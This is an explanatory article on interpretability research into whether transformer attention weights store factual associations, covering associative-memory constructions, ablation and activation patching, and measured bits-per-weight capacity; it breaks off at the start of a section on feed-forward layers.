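# Whether transformer attention stores semantic information, and whether that information can be traced

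## What storing and tracing mean in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its weights, until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. No one enters facts by hand, but a trained model given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" will normally continue with "German", so its weights must hold something that ties the name to the language.

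In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes two hypotheses about where knowledge is stored. One places it in the feed-forward layers, and the other gives attention the larger role. A related question is whether an output such as "German" can be traced back to whatever produced it. Both questions are difficult, partly because "store" and "trace" each cover several claims that require different evidence.

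Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, which here are Angela Merkel, mother tongue and German. The prompt follows a common template. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses it for false statements, such as "The mother tongue of Rainer Maria Rilke is French."

### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let each of the seven words in the Merkel prompt be one token. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. From there on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

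$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Real models also have bias terms, layer normalisation and an encoding of word order, which complicate the formulas without changing the argument. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position, "is", into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds available to later layers unless something removes it.

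An attention head has two jobs at each position $i$. It sets how much to draw on each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and it sets what to take from there. Three weight matrices give every position a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each of a small size $d_h$, often 64 or 128. The head compares queries with keys, mixes the values accordingly, and uses a fourth matrix, $W_O$, to bring the result back to the size of the residual stream:

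$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the scaled scores at the final position are 4 for "Merkel", 2 for "tongue" and 0 for each of the other five tokens. The softmax gives "Merkel" a weight of about 0.82, "tongue" 0.11 and each of the others 0.015, so most of what this head adds at "is" comes from the vector at "Merkel".

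The four matrices act only in pairs. The comparison $q_i^\top k_j$ equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so a single query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. Likewise, $W_O v_j$ equals $W_O W_V x_j$, so a single output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, which matters for the question of storage. One head's OV matrix might copy the vector at "Merkel" to the final position unchanged, while another's might turn the direction for "Merkel" into the direction for "German". Both heads could have the same attention weights, but only the second has the association between "Merkel" and "German" in its own parameters.

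A layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their outputs. With $H$ heads,

$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j$$

The feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position, with the attention output already added in most designs, and passes it through a wide hidden layer:

$$m_i = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,(x_i + a_i)\right) = \sum_{n} \sigma\left(w_n^\top (x_i + a_i)\right) u_n$$

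The hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Neuron $n$ compares the incoming vector with a row $w_n$ of the input matrix, and the non-linearity $\sigma$ (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero) determines how strongly it responds. The neuron then contributes its output vector $u_n$, scaled by that response. The formula uses only the vector at the current position, so a feed-forward layer at "is" cannot use the name "Merkel" until an attention head has brought information about it there.

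### Weights and activations

The matrices in the formulas are weights, which stay fixed after training and are the same for every prompt. The vectors $x$, $q$, $k$ and $v$ are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. Weights and activations can both hold information. For example, if a prompt opens with "In this novel, Angela Merkel grew up speaking Danish", the model may well go on to call her mother tongue Danish without any change to its weights.

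Transformer software keeps a prompt's keys and values longer than other activations, saving them in a key-value cache for reuse. They can be reused because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so adding new tokens doesn't change them. Jia and colleagues report a usage that calls the weights a model's long-term memory, and the hidden states and the cache its short-term memory. Attention trivially stores information in the cache, but whether the QK and OV matrices store information after ordinary training is contested.

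Information stored in weights is easily confused with information present in activations, because activations are computed partly from weights. By a middle layer, the vector at "Merkel" may already include something about German, put there by earlier feed-forward layers. A later head will then cache a value that includes it too. An experimenter who finds "German" in that value has found it in the activations of one run, but has learned nothing yet about the head's own weights. Some of the work that Jia and colleagues list under the attention hypothesis has this limit. One study made a model more truthful by shifting the activations of selected heads during a run, which shows that the heads matter to the answer but gives little evidence about what their matrices store.

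Both weights and activations can hold items in superposition, where a network stores more items than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, three items fit into two dimensions as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. If one item is present and the network reads along each direction, the right one returns 1 and the other two return $-\tfrac12$, which a non-linearity can set to zero. All three items use the first coordinate, so it isn't specific to any one of them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards superposition with a 50-layer model. Halfway through it, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their output. Tracing the link from Merkel to German may therefore involve many weights, each of which is also used for unrelated facts.

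### Tracing an output to a token, a document or a component

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attempts to explain an output by whether they trace it to the input, the training data or the parts of the model. The techniques overlap, but one kind of explanation can't replace another.

Tracing the output "German" to the prompt token "Merkel" means claiming that the output depended on that token. The natural test is to replace "Merkel" with another name, such as "Macron", and see whether the output changes. Many methods instead compute a score from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that gradient scores, like most attribution scores, are associations relative to a chosen reference, and are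 causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Even a sound trace to "Merkel" leaves most of the fact unexplained, because the word "German" isn't in the prompt.

To trace an output to a training document is to claim that the model would have answered differently without that document. The direct test is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for every document in a large corpus would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate it. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to estimate how the output would change if one training example had more or less weight.

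More computing power would also not solve the problem of redundant documents. If ten thousand pages imply that Merkel speaks German, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero even though together they produced the answer. Leaving out whole sets of documents helps, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the number of possible sets doubles with every document added. The final weights don't show which documents contributed either, because training adds many small updates to the same matrices, so that $W_{\text{final}} = W_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$, and the individual updates cannot be recovered from their sum. Tracing an answer to a document therefore requires something besides the final weights, such as the training data or a log of the training run.

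To trace an answer to a component is to claim that a particular head, neuron or layer contributed to it. The simplest test is ablation, which means removing the component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model loses. Zero is convenient, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input that later layers receive. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average output, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different prompt.

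Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run, to see whether the output changes. An experimenter following the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) could run "The mother tongue of Emmanuel Macron is" and save the activations, then run the Merkel prompt with one head's output replaced by the saved one and measure how far "French" gains on "German". Repeating this for every head and layer shows where the model treats the two people differently. It does not reveal components that register only that the answer should be a language, because both prompts call for one.

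The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting the Macron vector into the Merkel run tests whether the original vector was necessary to keep the answer "German", while putting the Merkel vector into the Macron run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "German". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the measure and the second prompt could also lead to different interpretations. Causal tracing is a variant of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

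### Storing a fact and being necessary for it

If an experimenter ablates a head and the model stops answering "German", the result shows only that retrieval needs this head, meaning that the answer fails without it. Showing that the head does store the fact requires evidence from the weights that ordinary training put the association there, along with a demonstration that the model uses those weights on real prompts. The claim that the head can store the fact is weaker. It means that some setting of the head's weights would do it, which a proof or a purpose-built small model is enough to establish.

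Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which only one of the last two claims holds. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture by raising the logit for "Prize". Disabling the head removes the answer, because the neuron then receives only "Peace". But the head would have copied any other word just as well, and the link to "Prize" is in the neuron's weights. The Merkel prompt could work the same way. A head that only copies might carry the name to the final position, where a feed-forward layer converts it into "German". Ablating that head would ruin the answer for Merkel, Macron and everyone else, even though its weights contain no fact about any of them.

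Patching doesn't establish where information is stored either. In the toy circuit, restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to bring back "Prize", and the neuron happens to be the right component. But the neuron comes last, so its restored output includes whatever the head contributed. Restoring any vector close enough to the circuit's output would also bring back "Prize", whether or not the component that wrote it stored anything.

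Ablation can also miss a component that matters. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then partly replace its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was doing little.

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some property from a component's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Combining a probe with ablation and repair seems to provide stronger evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much stronger on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

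In the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Probes could read the type of problem from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's own output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control transfer between prompts that asked for the same operation raised it by 1.338. So the head was carrying general context from its prompt rather than a distinct instruction to add. A head can therefore pass several standard tests without carrying the information those tests seemed to find. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, all of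 which involved computation, so it doesn't show where facts are stored.

Ordinary training can store associations between tokens in attention weights. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) multiplied the OV matrices of heads in GPT-2 (2019) by the embedding matrix on both sides. This gives a table of how strongly each input token promotes each output token, with no prompt involved. Among the strongest entries for one head were "von" to "German", "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". The table is an approximation, because in a real run earlier layers have already altered the vectors the head receives.

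They are also associations with name fragments, not with any particular person. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues raise this problem for interpretability work in general in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. A model may output that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it stores that fact, or because her name sounds Swedish. The same doubt applies to "German" after "Angela Merkel". One check would be to give the model an invented person with a similar name. If the output is still "German", a correct answer about Merkel is no evidence that the model stores a fact about her, and successfully tracing that answer might lead only to a rule about names.

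## How attention weights can store associations

To store the link from "Hiro" to "Japanese", an attention head's OV matrix must turn the vector for "Hiro" into the vector for "Japanese". A head that stores thousands of such links must use the same matrix for all of them. Researchers have known since at least the 1970s how to build such a matrix using only multiplication and addition.

### A matrix as a memory

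Let $e$ be the vector for an input and $u$ the vector for the output that should go with it. Their outer product, $u e^\top$, is a matrix with the number $u_i e_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Multiplying it by $e$ gives $u\,(e^\top e)$, which is exactly $u$ if $e$ has length 1. Multiplying it by another input $e'$ gives $u$ again, but scaled by the overlap $e^\top e'$. To store many pairs, one adds up their outer products:

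$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output paired with input $x$. To read the memory, one multiplies $W$ by an input vector and picks the output whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. An unembedding matrix also scores tokens by dot product.

Two dimensions are enough to see this work and then fail. Let the inputs be France $(1, 0)$ and Japan $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the outputs Paris $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo $(0, 1)$. The sum of the two outer products is

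$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the France vector gives $(1, 0.6)$, so Paris scores 1.0 and Tokyo 0.6. Multiplying by the Japan vector gives $(0.6, 1)$, which reverses the scores. The memory recalls both capitals even though the two input vectors overlap by 0.6.

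Now add Italy $(0.8, -0.6)$ with Rome $(-1, 0)$. The matrix becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the scores change as follows:

| Input | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.2 | **0.6** | −0.2 |
| Japan | 0.6 | **1.0** | −0.6 |
| Italy | −0.2 | 0.0 | **0.2** |

France now returns Tokyo. The reason is that every stored pair contributes to every score:

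$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{x'} \left(u_y^\top u_{f(x')}\right)\left(e_{x'}^\top e_x\right)$$

France's own pair still adds 1 to the score for Paris. But Italy overlaps with France by 0.8, and Rome points the opposite way from Paris, so the Italian pair subtracts 0.8. Unwanted contributions from other pairs are called interference.

No single weight in this matrix stores the capital of France. The top-left weight, 0.2, is 1 from the French pair minus 0.8 from the Italian pair, and those two parts can't be recovered from 0.2 alone. Setting this weight to zero changes the scores for all three countries, including Rome's score for Italy, which rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The bottom row came entirely from the Japanese pair, but it also makes France return Tokyo.

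Plain addition causes the wrong answer here. A matrix of the same size with the rows $(0.3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ recalls all three capitals, and training could find a similar one.

In realistic dimensions, even plain addition works well. Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If all the outputs are different, each unwanted term multiplies two such overlaps, so its size is about $1/d$. The terms have random signs, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The correct pair contributes 1, which should exceed this interference until $N$ gets close to $d^2$. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that, with random vectors, the simple sum recalls all $N$ pairs with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor that grows only with powers of $\log N$. A matrix has $d^2$ weights,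 so the number of pairs it can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. Vectors at right angles to each other would not interfere, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions.

The theorem requires every input to have a different output, but real facts often share outputs. For example, millions of people have German as their mother tongue. When inputs share an output, the unwanted terms between them contain only one small overlap instead of two, and the capacity of a purely linear memory can fall as low as $d$.

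An OV matrix can be a memory of this kind. If a head attends to "France", and the vector there still resembles the token's embedding, the head writes roughly $W_{OV}\, e_{\text{France}}$ at the current position. The unembedding can then turn that into a high logit for "Paris". An OV matrix is restricted because $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ passes every vector through only $d_h$ dimensions. Nichani and colleagues proved that a matrix with this restriction can store about $d_h \times d$ pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768 and heads of size 64, that product is 49,152. The products for the 12 heads in one layer add up to $768^2$, the same as for one unrestricted matrix.

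Gradient descent easily produces such sums. Starting from zero weights, one step on a simple loss that decreases as the correct output's score increases gives exactly $\sum u_{f(x)} e_x^\top$, with one term for each training pair.

A feed-forward layer can store pairs too, and its non-linearity suppresses interference. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the input weights are random and the output vectors contain the stored associations. With enough neurons, the layer returns approximately

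$$\sum_{x'} u_{f(x')} \left(e_{x'}^\top e_x\right)^k$$

which is the old sum with each input overlap raised to a power $k$. Applied to the three countries with $k = 3$, this leaves the correct overlap at 1 but shrinks 0.8 to 0.512 and 0.6 to 0.216. France then gives Paris a score of 0.488 and Tokyo 0.216, and the other two capitals also come out right. The theorem that follows from a refined version of this idea gives a layer with $m$ neurons a capacity of about $m \times d$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The layer has $2md$ weights, so per weight it does about as well as a linear memory. Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory on simple one-to-one pairs, counting a set as stored at 99% accuracy, and the measured capacities grew as the theorems predict.

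### Facts in a one-layer transformer

Recalling a fact requires both a subject and a relation, and a prompt also contains other words. Nichani and colleagues built an artificial task with both features, using $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each of the $SR$ combinations has one correct answer. A prompt has one subject token and one relation token at random positions among meaningless noise tokens, followed by an end marker, where the model must give the answer. Each relation has at most $D$ possible answers, and no two relations share an answer. In the theoretical analysis, the token embeddings are random and fixed, so the model cannot store facts in them.

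One attention layer with no feed-forward layer can solve the task. The construction divides the subject and relation tokens among the heads, so that head $h$ is responsible for a set $\mathcal{S}_h$. Its QK matrix is itself a sum of outer products, linking the end marker to every token in the set:

$$W_{QK}^{h} \approx \beta \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}_h} e_{\text{end}}\, e_z^\top$$

With a large $\beta$, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on a token from $\mathcal{S}_h$ if the prompt contains one. The QK matrix therefore filters out the noise tokens, but it contains no answers.

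The answers are in the OV matrix. For each subject it stores all the answers that go with that subject, added together in superposition, and it does likewise for each relation:

$$W_{OV}^{h} \propto \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}_h} \; \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_z} e_a\, e_z^\top P_h$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_z$ is the set of answers that go with $z$, and $P_h$ is a random projection that keeps the matrix within the head's $d_h$ dimensions. Suppose the relations are capital and language, and the prompt contains "France" and "capital". The head responsible for "France" writes the vectors for Paris and French. The head responsible for "capital" writes the vectors for Paris, Tokyo, Rome and every other capital. Only Paris is in both sets, so it scores about 2 when the two outputs are added, while the other answers score about 1 or 0. The fact that the capital of France is Paris is therefore split across the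 two heads, and neither stores all of it.

This construction relies heavily on the rule that relations never share answers. Suppose the table includes the relations birthplace and place of death, and the question is where Beethoven was born. The head for "Beethoven" writes both Bonn and Vienna. The head for "birthplace" writes every city in which someone in the table was born, which may well include both, in which case the two cities tie. A feed-forward layer could in principle break the tie because it can respond to the combination of subject and relation.

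Theorem 3 of the paper states how large the attention-only model must be. With high probability over the random vectors, weights exist that answer every prompt correctly if

$$d \gtrsim \max(R, D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H d_h \gtrsim S + R$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least proportional to, up to logarithmic factors". The second condition gives the heads enough room to tell all the subjects and relations apart. The first leaves enough dimensions for the lists of answers in superposition. An attention layer has $4Hdd_h$ weights, so when $R$ is at least $D$ and there are at least as many subjects as relations, the conditions require a number of weights roughly proportional to $SR$, the number of facts. The construction is less economical when a few relations have many possible answers. With 10 relations and 1,000 answers each, the required width depends on the 1,000, and the layer needs around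 a hundred times as many weights for each fact. Much real knowledge, such as birthplaces, has this shape.

Theorem 4 adds a feed-forward layer of $m$ neurons and gives it the job of storage. The heads now only copy, so that the vector at the end marker becomes $e_s + e_r$, and the feed-forward layer maps each such sum to its answer. The conditions become

$$d \gtrsim 1, \qquad H d_h \gtrsim S + R, \qquad m \gtrsim \max_a C(a), \qquad m d \gtrsim SR$$

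where $C(a)$ is the number of subject-relation pairs that have the answer $a$. The proof also assumes a polynomial non-linearity of sufficiently high degree. The condition on the heads is the same as before, because attention must still fetch the subject and the relation even when it stores no answers.

Between these two extremes, a model can trade one kind of weight for the other. Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on a fixed table with $S = 32$, $R = 32$ and $D = 8$, which makes 1,024 facts. Accuracy stayed close to 100% as they replaced feed-forward weights with attention weights, as long as the attention layer was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. In another experiment, the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total number of weights for a wide range of shapes. This suggests trained models can use both parts for storage at once.

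No cleverer design could do much better. To answer everything correctly, a model must contain enough bits to specify the table, and Nichani and colleagues proved that for large random tables this takes at least

$$B \ge SR \log D + (1 - c)\, RD \log\left(|V| / D\right)$$

bits, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term covers the choice of one answer out of $D$ for each pair. For the 1,024 facts above it comes to $1{,}024 \times \log_2 8 = 3{,}072$ bits. The second term covers which words are possible answers to each relation at all. The bound applies to any way of storing the table, including ones that look nothing like a transformer, and the two constructions come within logarithmic factors of it.

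An existence proof doesn't show that training will find the weights, so Nichani and colleagues analysed training in a simpler model, with a single head, no softmax and token vectors at right angles to each other. They proved that gradient descent in very small steps eventually reaches zero loss, but that if there are far more subjects than relations, the weights for relations grow first while those for subjects stay close to zero. For a while, the model therefore answers from the relation alone. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country.

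In an experiment by Nichani and colleagues with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss fell to $\log 8$, the loss from guessing at random among a relation's eight possible answers, and stayed there before dropping to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects in this setup, so the effect seems to hold more broadly than the proof shows. The plateau also appeared in a head with an ordinary softmax and random vectors. It likely occurs because each relation appeared in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in only a sixteenth, so training had more chances to adjust the weights for relations. Nichani and colleagues call this plateau a hallucination stage. During it, the OV matrix already contains real associations from training, but none of them concerns a particular subject.

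### Associations in small trained models

Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2021 how to read associations directly from the weights of a one-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward layers. Multiplying out the model's formula splits its logits into separate paths. One path runs straight from the embedding $W_E$ to the unembedding $W_U$, and the product $W_U W_E$ is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a path with two more tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

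$$W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E$$

The QK table gives the attention score from each current token to each earlier token. The OV table shows which next tokens each earlier token promotes, like the GPT-2 table that linked "Hiro" to "Japanese". Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" where an earlier token A and a current token B make C more likely. In "keep … in mind", for example, "keep" and "in" make "mind" more likely.

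Since the two tables are separate, B affects only how strongly the head attends to A, not what A contributes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If one head learns both, its OV table links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay", whatever the current token is, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay". Another head, or the direct path from "in", can correct the error. This is the same weakness as in the Beethoven example, where adding up two lists doesn't give the same result as looking up a combination.

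These tables are much larger than the matrices used to compute them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an OV table has 2.5 billion entries, but a head of size 64 in a model of width 768 has only 98,304 weights in its value and output matrices. The entries therefore cannot vary independently, and a strong one may be partly a side effect of others. The tables also do not fully predict the model's behaviour. The softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in the prompt, so the effect of "keep" also depends on which other tokens are there.

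In models with more than one layer, attention weights can store a procedure instead of facts. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer model and analyzed its weight matrices as sums of outer products. They listed the associations each matrix should contain in theory, then measured how many it recalled during training. The model learned an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Hiro Tanaka" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Tanaka" a more likely prediction when "Hiro" appears again.

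The model learned overall statistics about which token follows which before the induction head. Within the induction head, the output associations came first, which then allowed the key and query matrices to learn where to attend. These output associations link each token to itself so that the head can copy it. They are associations in attention weights, in the form the theory describes, but they contain no information about the world. Finding outer products in an attention matrix is therefore not enough to show that it stores facts.

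### How much fits in a weight

Theorems with unspecified constants can't be used to calculate how many facts a real network can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random, which gives about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. Because the data are random, a model can predict them only by storing them, and its remaining loss on the relevant tokens shows how many bits it still lacks.

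GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Depth and width hardly affected the 2-bit figure, and it held when the weights were rounded to 8 bits each. After further training on questions, the models could also give the facts in other forms, so the figure measures more than memorised sentences.

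Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models with no feed-forward layers. When each fact was presented 1,000 times, capacity was still about 2 bits per weight. At 100 presentations, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them had almost no effect. So attention layers can store facts as densely as feed-forward layers, but they need more repetition.

This result is easy to overinterpret because it measures bits per weight rather than total storage. In a standard layer, attention has about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward part about $8d^2$, so removing the feed-forward layers removes roughly two-thirds of the weights in the model's layers. At the same number of bits per weight, the smaller model stores correspondingly less. The models were also trained without feed-forward layers. When a model has both kinds of layer, training might still put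 most of the facts in one of them.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, from models trained on sequences of random tokens. It measures memorisation by how much a trained model helps compress its training data. Describing one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, describing that token using the model's predictions takes 1 bit, so the model has memorised the other 10. The model's capacity is the total number of bits memorised across the dataset, measured once larger datasets no longer increase that total.

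Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Small models with 1 to 8 layers averaged 3.51 bits when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little. The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits don't necessarily conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had to extract from varied English sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted everything that helped to reproduce meaningless strings.

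In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues add a third place for storage, the embeddings. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could learn every fact in a random table of subjects, relations and objects. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. For tables of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The largest table needed just 4,617 weights in the attention and feed-forward layers.

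That would be about 150 bits per weight, which is impossible for ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The figure is so high because it leaves out the embeddings. Each of the 16,640 entities had its own token and trained vector, and these vectors made up 99% of the model. Counting all the weights, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for the larger tables, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The facts must be largely in the embeddings, whereas Nichani and colleagues had fixed theirs at random values.

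Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45. By their formula for model size, about 25,000 of that second model's 33,600 weights were outside the embedding table. When there are fewer entity vectors to store facts in, the model has to store more of the facts in its layers. Large language models are somewhere in between, because they build most names from several tokens that other names also use. The experiment doesn't separate attention weights from feed-forward weights, and it isn't yet known whether the logarithmic rule holds for larger tables.

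### Training with random attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested which weights memorisation needs by leaving some at their random starting values and training only the rest. They used three variants of a Llama-style model. Frozen-QK leaves the query and key matrices untrained, Frozen-MLP leaves the feed-forward layers untrained, and MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random mixture of positions that does not depend on the input. Value weights remain trainable in all three.

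The memorisation test used $512^2 = 262{,}144$ random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so it carried 9 bits.

| Model | Pairs recalled | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The standard model recalled every pair, so its real capacity may be higher than 2.98. Freezing the feed-forward layers lowered recall by far the most. It removed half of the trainable weights, but recall fell by much more than half, and the remaining weights stored less each. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable weights but lowered recall by 31 percentage points, so training them evidently helps the other parts store more. Training them isn't essential, though, because the standard model, Frozen-QK and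 MixiT all reached 100% in a less demanding version of the test.

The ranking was very different when the pairs were in the prompt and the model had to find the right one. Frozen-MLP scored 100%, Frozen-QK 97% and MixiT 11%. MixiT uses a fixed mixture of positions, so it cannot adapt to what the prompt contains. Frozen-QK can, even though its query and key matrices are random, because training still shapes the vectors that those matrices compare. On ordinary web text, Frozen-QK's log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.16, compared with 3.05 for the standard model and 4.08 for MixiT.

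Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorising, with help from attention. Their results support this for models that have both parts and train for a limited time. The results are harder to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers lose no capacity per weight. Training time may explain some of the difference, since Allen-Zhu and Li also found a loss when each fact appeared only 100 times. Another possible reason is that a frozen random layer, unlike a missing one, still adds its untrained output to the residual stream.

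None of the three variants in the experiments freezes the value and output weights while training everything else. This would also be the most direct test of storage in attention, because Nichani's construction stores the answers in the OV matrix. MixiT memorises well, which shows that storage doesn't require a learned attention pattern, but its trained value weights may still hold some of the pairs.

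### From small models to large ones

All these capacities were measured in small models, mostly trained only on random facts or random strings. Real training data are messier, which can lower capacity. With 100 presentations per fact, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk. A large model must also use the same weights for grammar and reasoning, and many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times during its training.

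There is some evidence that storing facts uses up weights in large models too. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on factual questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size. The relationship is loose, so a size estimated from a model's score can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any given token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use. Most of the extra weights are in feed-forward layers, so this is consistent with facts being stored there, but a correlation across models from 19 developers is weak evidence of where any fact is stored.

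Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use anything like their constructions, and whether a probe could locate a particular fact in attention or in a feed-forward layer. In their experiment with 1,024 facts, models with very different shares of attention and feed-forward weights answered the same questions equally well, so a correct answer does not show which of the two holds the fact.

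## How feed-forward layers store associations

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers, so they would have room for most of a model's facts even if attention stored just as much per weight. The best-known account of how they store facts treats each neuron as a memory entry that detects a pattern and writes a vector when the pattern appears.

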